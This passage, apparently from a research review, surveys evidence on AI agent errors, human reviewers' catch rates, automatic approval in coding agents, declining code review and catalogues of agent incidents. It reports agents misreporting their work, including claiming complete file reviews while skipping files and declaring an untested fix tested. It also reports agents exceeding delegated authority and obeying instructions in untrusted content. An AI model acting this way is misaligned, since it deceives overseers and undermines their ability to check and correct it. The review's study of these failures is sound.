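The log of a run includes the agent's own explanation, which may not match what happened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth et al., 2026) studied coding agents that had to review a set of files. The agents skipped files in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. About 54% of all runs therefore ended with a report that hid missing work.

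False reports can arise without any agent clearly claiming something untrue. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a case in which an agent had to test a repair to a program that draws charts. The test opened a window that a person had to operate, so it produced no useful result. The agent described what the test should show, concluded that the problem was solved, and added that the output was "just an example". The planning agent left out that qualification, declared the repair tested and ended the task.

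A log kept by the tools themselves would have exposed this, because it would contain no completed test. Such a log can show which files an agent opened and which payments it sent, but not why the agent chose them.

Replaying a run can test a suspected cause if it is done in a copy of the system, but a replay against live systems can cause further damage. In UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark, agents that retried after losing a confirmation message duplicated their action in 53% of trials. A unique label on each request lets the receiving system ignore repeats. In another benchmark, LIMBO, labelling every change cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. This works only if the retry carries the same label as the original request. If an agent writes the request afresh, the system may treat it as new.

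### How often agents correct their errors

Collections of failed runs can't show how often an error leads to failure, because they leave out the runs in which agents recovered and succeeded. Some failed runs do include recoveries, though. In 11 of the 88 Who&When runs, Claude placed the start of the failure at a later step than the one humans had labelled. In most of these, the labelled step was a real error, but the agents repaired it before a different error caused the run to fail.

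An agent's ability to recover from an error depends heavily on whether it gets a clear sign that something has gone wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in agents' tools and found that the agents flagged 91% of explicit error messages but only 59% of plausible wrong values. An invoice agent will therefore probably notice when the accounting system rejects a date, but it is less likely to notice that a valid account number belongs to someone else.

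Small differences in recovery matter a lot over a long run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If agents never repair an error, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% survive. These inputs are invented, and estimating real values would require logs of both successful and failed runs.

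## Experiments on people who check the work of agents

When an invoice agent misses a wrong account number, the company depends on the person who approves the payment to catch it. The break-even examples are based on the assumption that this person catches 70% of bad invoices. Researchers have measured how well reviewers catch errors in AI work, mostly by giving them flawed work and counting the errors they find.

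### Better recommendations, less effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick the applicants whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them to work without an algorithm or with recommendations from one that was always right, right about 85% of the time, or right about 75% of the time. He told them how good their algorithm was and let them practise before the 32 applications that counted.

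Recruiters with the 85% algorithm spent less time on each application than those with the 75% algorithm and followed its advice more often. They were also slightly less accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account, not when Dell'Acqua counted right and wrong decisions. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference in accuracy.

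He explains this with a model in which a recruiter can always find the right answer with enough effort. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her and the effort of checking subtracts 0.2. Checking then gives her 0.8, while accepting a recommendation gives her an average of 0.75 with the weaker algorithm and 0.85 with the better one. She therefore checks everything the weaker algorithm recommends and gets every decision right, but she checks nothing the better algorithm recommends and gets 15% of her decisions wrong.

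The real recruiters made many mistakes even when they made an effort. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the paper's regression results that they were right 72.3% of the time with no algorithm, 75.4% with the weaker one and 74.4% with the better one. The better algorithm alone would have been right 85% of the time. Collins doubts that the one-point gap between the two algorithm groups would replicate, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. He also notes that the recruiters' instructions described the better algorithm more positively, which may have caused some of the effect.

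The ten-point loss from human review matters more than the one-point gap. The break-even condition assumes that a reviewer never spoils correct work. If a share $e$ of the work is wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share $d$ of the wrong cases but overturns a share $f$ of the right ones, her check reduces errors only if

$$d\,e > f\,(1-e)$$

With the 85% algorithm, $e$ is 0.15. For accuracy to fall to 74.4%, recruiters must have overruled about one in eight of its correct recommendations, or more if they also caught some of its mistakes. Someone who approves invoices would probably overturn fewer correct decisions, because she can look up the purchase order, whereas the recruiters had to guess at maths ability from a CV.

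### When the agent has a job title

Some companies give an agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its chart.

About a week later, 813 of the same managers took part in an experiment and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Finance managers checked budgets and the others checked job descriptions. Everyone in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied the introduction. Managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, or that a human employee called Alex had. They could then ask for another reviewer, and they divided 100 points of responsibility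 for the documents among themselves, their team, their leadership and the AI system.

The table compares the "AI tool" and "AI employee" labels. The error-finding figures cover the 713 managers who submitted reviewed documents.

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | Change with "AI employee" | Agents on chart: AI tool | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
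| Asked for another reviewer, at a possible cost | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility put on themselves | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility put on the AI system | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

In the whole sample, none of these changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The larger effects appear only among managers whose organisations already list agents on their charts. The difference in the label's effect between these managers and the rest is significant at the 1% level for requesting another reviewer and at the 5% level for finding errors, but only at the 10% level for responsibility. Wiles and colleagues also report a 16% fall in error-catching for this subgroup, measured by a score that combines how many errors a manager found with how many of the passages they flagged were really wrong.

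The "human employee" label did not produce a similar decline, so the word "employee" alone can't explain it. Compared with the "AI tool" label, the "human employee" label moved about 12 points of responsibility onto the manager's team and about 14 points off the AI system, which had no part in the drafting. The managers' own share did not change significantly. A company can discipline a person on the team, but not an AI system. One manager said of an AI mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

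Nearly every manager asked for another reviewer when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers added a stake. Managers who asked gained reward tickets if they had found fewer than half the errors, and lost tickets if they had found more. In organisations with agents on the chart, the "AI employee" label raised the request rate from 50% to about 72%. These managers found only about 30% of the errors, so most of them were right to ask. By the study's own measure, the label increased how often managers made the correct choice about asking by about 17 percentage points. Wiles and colleagues worry, however, that managers use a second review as a substitute for careful checking. A second reviewer could catch some of the errors the first one missed, but the company would then pay for two checks.

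The paper is a preliminary draft, and its subgroup result should be replicated before anyone relies on the size of the effect. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, it had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign which organisations put agents on their charts. Those that did tended to be larger and to have more junior managers. The researchers found no similar pattern when they split the sample by firm size, industry or managers' use of AI, but some other difference between the organisations might still explain the result.

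### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked more closely at where people go wrong when they check an agent's work. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills write small programs with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained an error that the automatic checks caught. In the other two, it contained a *silent defect*, an error that the automatic checks missed. The instructions explained that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code.

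One silent defect was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did at least one check beyond the automatic one in 65 of the 71 tasks. But in 23 tasks the extra checks were generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its work, and in five they tested for a plausible but unrelated problem.

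Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks, so the claim in the paper's conclusion that they never did is too strong. In five of those tasks they misread the evidence, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A finance manager can fail in the same ways, by opening the supplier's file and not noticing that the account number is different, or by noticing the difference but entering another wrong number.

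Participants were, on average, almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so a company can't rely on confidence to decide which approvals need a second look. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on fixing it. When they fixed a defect, they also spent a larger share of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judges reviewers by how many actions they take could easily favour the worse ones.

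Knowledge of the work seemed to help more than familiarity with agents. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task whose automatic checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call this result suggestive. It fits older research on complacency, and someone reviewing an invoice agent that is usually right will see many correct cases between errors.

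### A clearer record of the agent's work

Reviewers might catch more errors if the agent's log were easier to read. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies, each of 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, part of a system called Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows its steps with summaries and screenshots.

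In the first study, participants used the ordinary display and found it long-winded. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened in six cases, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants correctly judged 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may account for some of the differences. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a plan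 like "find the price, multiply by four visits, compare" is sensible even if the agent made up the price.

For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. They judged 72.9% correctly with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

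Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, although with so few people this difference could be due to chance. Those who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one.

The ticks beside each requirement may be partly to blame, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. An approval screen with a green tick beside "supplier matched" has the same weakness if the tick only repeats the agent's report.

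### Using these catch rates

| Experiment | Work checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues, "AI tool" label | Budgets and job descriptions | 41% of planted errors |
| Wiles and colleagues, "AI employee" label, agents on chart | Budgets and job descriptions | About 30% of planted errors |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Short programs with silent defects | 39% of defects fixed |
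| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Answers from a web-browsing agent | 54% of wrong answers |

All of these are below the 70% assumed for the invoice reviewer. With 99% accuracy per step and a $2 check, the check would be worth paying for once an uncaught error costs about $16 if she catches 70% of bad invoices, about $20 if she catches 54%, and about $37 if she catches 30%. At 30%, she would miss about 1,270 of the year's 1,820 bad invoices, compared with about 550 at 70%. A low catch rate therefore leaves a company with more errors and less reason to pay for the check. That favours controls that don't depend on someone noticing errors, such as denying the agent permission to pay a new bank account.

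These rates are rough. Sampling error alone gives the 39% rate a range of about 28% to 51%, and the true range is probably wider because most participants contributed two tasks. The experiments also probably made reviewers miss more than they would at work. Managers had 20 minutes for five unfamiliar documents, and one programmer said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that he would check more if it mattered. At work, an experienced clerk would also know her suppliers, which could help her spot errors.

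Other features probably made the reviewers catch more. Errors were far more common than in most real work. Half of the answers in the display study were wrong, and so was the agent's code in four of every six programming tasks. People who keep finding errors have much more reason to keep looking than an invoice reviewer who sees about one bad invoice in 50. The invoice reviewer also does this work for months instead of an hour. Nobody knows which set of features had the larger effect.

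A reviewer's catch rate also depends on the kind of error. Dissanayake and colleagues designed their silent defects to pass the automatic checks. If a reviewer catches every obvious error and 39% of the silent ones, she reaches 70% overall only if about half of the errors are obvious. Her catch rate could therefore fall once automatic review removes the obvious errors, even if she works as carefully as before.

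### Changes to reviewing

None of these experiments shows that a redesigned review makes people catch more of an agent's errors. Better automatic checks have the most direct support. Participants in the programming study readily identified faulty code when a check failed, so a test that exposes an otherwise unnoticed defect should help. In the billing example, that test would make a charge and then refund the same amount. But someone has to think of the test in advance.

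Feedback may also help people catch more errors. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants did extra checks about as often as before, but they aimed the checks better and understood the results better. Everyone got the feedback, so the improvement may have come from practice instead. A company could test this by adding invoices with known errors to a reviewer's queue and telling her afterwards which ones she missed. This would also measure her catch rate, but the company would have to stop those invoices before payment.

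Calling the agent a tool costs nothing, and it helped in a randomised comparison, but only in organisations with agents on their org charts. Wiles and colleagues also sensibly recommend naming a person who is accountable for each agent and setting minimum standards for review, but their experiment didn't test either measure.

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the better algorithm alone would have beaten the weaker algorithm paired with a recruiter by almost ten points. The experiment is therefore a poor argument for buying a less accurate AI, although Dell'Acqua suggests that one may give a company the best combined result because people stay more alert.

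### Loss of skill

A single session can't show whether people become worse at the work after months of relying on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of such a decline in only one study. Budzyń and colleagues examined the records of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland had performed without AI. They compared procedures from the three months before the centres introduced software that helps to detect growths in the bowel with those from the three months after.

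Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4%. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The design can't show that the software caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and a changing mix of patients as other possible explanations. For example, if doctors began using the software mainly on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, they would find fewer in the remaining patients without having lost any skill. Three months is also too short to show whether a decline would continue, level off or reverse.

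Later papers have treated the finding as a warning that needs follow-up. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a short commentary, advises interpreting it with caution but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave. A later prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, examined the question because evidence was still scarce. The effect may also differ for beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

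The comparison with office work is loose, because the doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves while the software helped them look. A clerk whose agent handles 194 of 200 invoices gets much less practice. If the Polish result does reflect lost skill, the clerk might lose more than the doctors did.

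## Measurements from working deployments

The reviewers in these experiments worked for about an hour on errors that the researchers had mostly chosen, and no company lost money when they missed one. Companies that give agents real work could supply better evidence, because they have thousands of cases with real consequences. So far, they have mostly published how much work agents do and how often people step in.

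### How much companies delegate

In 2025, most companies with working agents let them do only a little at a time. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They found that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. In 74% of cases, the builders rely mainly on people to evaluate the agent's output.

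These percentages come from far fewer than 306 systems. Only 86 responses described an agent in production or pilot use. Because all questions were optional, only 60 people answered the one about steps and 31 the one about evaluation. Sampling error alone gives the 74% figure a range of about 57% to 86%.

Keeping runs short limits how far errors can build up. At 99% accuracy per step, 9.6% of ten-step runs contain an error, compared with 18.2% of twenty-step runs. Interviewees also described limits that work even if nobody notices an error. One team's agent investigates outages and writes a report for engineers but cannot change the live system. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had fixed the order of the main steps in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with automatic checks.

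Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found survey participants largely through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Companies with reckless deployments were probably also less likely to volunteer. Only 39% compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, which is the comparison needed to judge whether work has been over-automated. Among those who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent, but they were judging systems they had helped to build.

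### Automatic approval and interruptions

A chance to intervene is worth little if people don't use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

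Anthropic thinks experienced users have found a better way to supervise. Instead of approving every action, they watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. But their oversight may have eroded, because more actions now take effect before anyone checks them. Interrupting an agent can stop it from writing more bad code, but can't reverse a payment it has already sent.

Neither rate measures what share of the agent's errors people caught, so the two can't settle the question. Users gave missing context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. These users may also have been unusual from the start. The automatic-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750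 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five sessions a day.

The favourable reading is plausible for software, because developers can run tests and restore an earlier version. Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower or take a different form where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

Anthropic also argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily across model releases, which suggests that people were giving existing models more autonomy. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

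The overhang may well exist, but that doesn't mean companies should give agents more autonomy. Anthropic, which sells the agent, contrasts these turns with an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The estimate comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and is for a 50% success rate in tests without real consequences. An agent that fails half the time may still need a check at the end, and whether more autonomy is worth having depends on the cost of those failures, which Anthropic didn't measure.

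The study includes a wider sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's manual checks showed that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% figure also makes the agents seem safer than they are, because most tool calls only read or edit something. If an invoice agent takes 20 steps and the last is an unrecoverable payment, only 5% of its actions are irreversible, even though it takes an irreversible action on every invoice.

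### More code changes and less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to examine how human checking changed as AI output grew among 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

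Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things changed during that period too. When He and colleagues compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they estimated that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.46. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Its review process had changed as well:

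| Share of pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Because the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, the number with no human review grew roughly ninefold. The number with a written human comment also rose by about two-thirds. Reviewers were therefore doing more work, but they couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests.

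He and colleagues found no visible fall in quality. *Reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. After merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

The company may have dropped checks that were catching little. Both before and after the change, people approved about half of its pull requests without comment, and some of those approvals may never have been worth much. But faults may also have gone unnoticed. He and colleagues call their result evidence against a sudden drop in quality and say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Even at a steady revert rate, 3.1 times as many changes would mean about three times as many reverts.

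As output grew, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, when it came to about $19 per pull request. These figures exclude other tools and the time people spent on review.

Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate was only about 50% before coding agents came into use, and it then fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source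 pull requests made by a person together with an AI closed without any explicit review. These figures can date quickly. According to later Anthropic research, the share of GitHub projects that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

### Code written and software released

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced:

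- 17.3 times as many lines of code
- 2.8 times as many commits (recorded sets of changes)
- 2.5 times as many pull requests
- 1.3 times as many releases

In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what the previous stage produces and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work. Take an invented case with one stage, in which code $A$ and human effort $H$ count equally and both start at 1. Output is then

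$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If AI raises $A$ to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

A company that measures its savings in code or pull requests will therefore overstate them. It may also underestimate how long checking takes. If pull requests rise 2.5 times and releases 1.3 times, each release contains almost twice as many pull requests, so reviewing a release as carefully as before takes almost twice as long.

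The study covers mostly public code and measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. It can't show whether the additional code contained more faults, or whether human review was blocking software that shouldn't have been released.

### Rollbacks, defects and incidents

In direct comparisons, AI-written code often causes more problems before release than after it. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) compared AI-written and human-written changes in a large production system. The AI-written changes received 1.92 times as many review comments that had to be resolved before submission as the human-written ones. They also had about 1.3 times the rate of failed builds and of faults found by automatic checks. Once in use, however, they were reverted at about 0.9 times the human rate.

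This is reassuring about AI-written code that has gone through a demanding review, but it is much weaker evidence about a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where a third of changes have no human reviewer. If review is what keeps the revert rate low, a manager who uses that rate to justify cutting review could cause the failures it seemed to rule out.

Other comparisons also mostly favour agents. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found changes that could break other software in 3.45% of 23,333 agent-written patches and 7.40% of 36,991 human-written ones. These were potential breakages, and the comparison doesn't show how many users they affected. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that results depend on the agent. Projects reverted commits by one agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than human commits. Yet for all three agents examined, when a person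 fixed a bug in a file, the last change to that file came from the agent less often than chance would predict. This is weak evidence of good quality, because the last change may not have caused the bug, and the measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed.

Errors that an agent corrects before saving its work don't appear in any of these records. *Between the Commits* (2026) looked for them in the session logs of one program written entirely by Claude. In 15 of 105 instances of writing code (14.3%), Claude made an error and corrected it before committing the change. Four of the 15 errors were in the program itself, and the rest concerned its tests. Failure rates based on a known number of attempts are rare, but this one comes from a single program. No comparable figure exists for human programmers, whose early mistakes also go unrecorded.

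Evidence on outages and other incidents is worse. According to TechTarget (2025), the 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found that AI use was no longer associated with slower delivery but was still associated with less stable software. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* says that *change failure rates*, the share of changes that cause a problem in use, have become more volatile. Many organisations' rates now move up or down by three percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. DX sells tools for measuring engineering teams, and movement in both directions does not show that AI makes failures more common overall.

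The most alarming figures are second-hand. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a blog post by 7ynk3r (2026), attributes to a 2026 DORA report a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. Both can be true of the same teams over the same period only if those teams more than halved their number of pull requests, but the post describes teams that are working faster. The two figures probably come from different data, so they can't be reliably combined into a failure rate. The post also gives a much smaller rise in the modelled change failure rate, from 5% to 6%.

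### Workflows of more than 200 steps at ZTE

Most office work lacks the automatic tests that software has. *Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build similar checks for documents at ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. One of ZTE's workflows turns a customer's requirements into a technical design in more than 200 steps. At first, the agents finished 50% of 120 test cases without human help. The team then kept the same language model but rebuilt the software around it. After that, the agents finished all 120 cases, and the average time fell from 440 minutes to 159.

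The new software runs activities in a fixed order and checks the output of each one before the next can use it. If a document fails the check, the agent has to redo it, up to three times. The agent can edit the documents but not the rules used to check them. The checks needed rebuilding because 7 of the 12 files that should have contained review rules in the old system were empty, and an empty file counted as a pass.

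Wang and colleagues work at ZTE and evaluated a system they had built themselves. They also changed the agents' access to company knowledge at the same time as the checks, so the jump from 50% to 100% doesn't show what the checks achieved. They ran separate controlled tests to find out:

| Set-up | Cases completed |
|---|---|
| Original system | 50% |
| With fixed rules and checks | 75% |
| With better search of company knowledge | 60% |
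| With both | 90% |
| Original system with longer instructions and more retries | 60% |

The last two set-ups used the same amount of computing, so the improvement didn't come merely from more computing. But the complete system reached only 90% here and 88% in a second experiment, so the 100% seems partly due to luck or the particular cases.

The 75% completion rate is far below what retries could achieve if failures were independent. The workflow has 11 main activities, so in that case a 50% completion rate would mean that each activity goes wrong about 6% of the time, and a perfect check with three retries would raise completion to almost 100%. A likely reason for the gap is that an agent that lacks necessary information will still lack it on the second attempt, which would explain why adding better search helped.

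The agents completed every case, but the completion rate doesn't show how much their documents left out. Wang and colleagues compared the documents with reference answers and measured *recall*, the share of the reference content that the agents included. In the full workflow, recall ranged from 78% for requirements analysis to 59% for component design. ZTE had set targets of 50% to 80%, so it may regard these documents as useful drafts.

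### Failure rates without costs

Hardly any reports on deployments give both the number of failures per task and their cost. ZTE reports completion and time, but not what happened when engineers used an incomplete design. He et al. report how often developers undid changes and how much the company spent on tools, but not the cost of a faulty change. Anthropic counts interruptions but not errors.

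Although its data are otherwise unusually good, the study by He and colleagues doesn't report what a human review costs, what share of faults it catches, or how often unreviewed changes contain faults. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the company over-automated when it let human review decline. Suppose a review costs $25 of an engineer's time and catches 40% of faults, and 2% of unreviewed changes contain one. Restoring review would then save money if the average fault costs more than $3,125. If only 0.5% of those changes contain a fault, the threshold rises to $12,500.

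Some of the missing numbers are hard to collect. One team that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed uses an agent to help with insurance approvals, and it learns of errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. But that team and at least one other already estimate how many errors get through by having experts check a random sample of the outputs that an AI judge rated as safe. The teams could tell whether the agent was worth it by combining this estimate with repair times and losses, then comparing the results with the same figures for the process it replaced.

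## Catalogues of reported incidents

Companies rarely publish how often their agents fail, but some failures become public through a news story, a customer's post or the company's own account. Several research teams have collected these reports into catalogues. The catalogues are good evidence of what has gone wrong in real use, but much weaker evidence of how often failures happen or what they cost.

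### How researchers build a catalogue

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record had to have a source they could open and a quotation from it establishing the event. They labelled each record for, among other things, whether the agent itself acted, whether an attacker was involved, and whether anyone suffered a real consequence. One person assigned the labels and a second checked all of them. The second person could see the first one's labels, so the check doesn't show whether two people working separately would agree.

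A quotation shows that someone made a claim, but not that the claim is true. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a project also called ROGUE-AI, used AI models to compare 253 incident reports with the most detailed source available. Of these reports, 76 needed correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model, and the sources contradicted two others. According to a headline in one of those two cases, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

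Searches also miss incidents. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 study from Carnegie Mellon University, Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched 3,754 records in two public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, for the names of agent products and for words such as "agent" and "bot". They read the sources behind 950 candidates and kept 695. They then checked a random 280 of the records that the search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the catalogue. At that rate, the search missed about 230 of the relevant incidents in the databases, or a quarter of them.

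Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) used an AI model to screen and label incidents for *The CASE Framework*. When they repeated the work with another company's model and settled the disagreements themselves, they added 13 incidents that the first model had excluded, and their final catalogue has only 62 incidents.

### Five catalogues compared

The largest collection of raw reports is the 7,246 public reports that Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered for the security firm Cyera in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. After sorting them with Claude and a manual review, they found 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Cyera sells protection against such incidents, including a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Kumar and colleagues disclose a similar conflict of interest, since their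 employer sells security products for agents.

| Catalogue | Sources | Period | What it includes | Size | Share with real harm | Commonest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 17 kinds of source | 2022 to 5 September 2026 | Failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses | 487 | 38% of all records; 24% where a generative system acted | Not ranked |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Two public databases | 2016 to June 2026 | Failures between a deployed system and people | 695 | All, by the inclusion rule | System went beyond what the user had delegated (261) |
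| Telukunta and colleagues | AI Incident Database, company accounts, researchers' disclosures | 2023 to July 2026 | Failures of multi-step agents, described in technical detail | 62 | Not reported | Weak control of a single agent (52) |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues | Web searches | January 2025 to October 2026 | Harm or a successful attack caused by an action the agent chose | 199 | 36% | Agent followed instructions in untrusted content (82) |
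| Halamish and Tokarev | Databases, research, press, online forums | September 2023 to May 2026 | Damage by AI systems that is relevant to companies | 344 | Unclear | Not ranked; deletion was the commonest damage (65) |

Cyera's share is unclear because its categories don't add up to either of its totals, 344 and 188 cases. It lists 137 cases of real-world damage, 59 of poor access control and 22 of exposed data, for a sum of 218.

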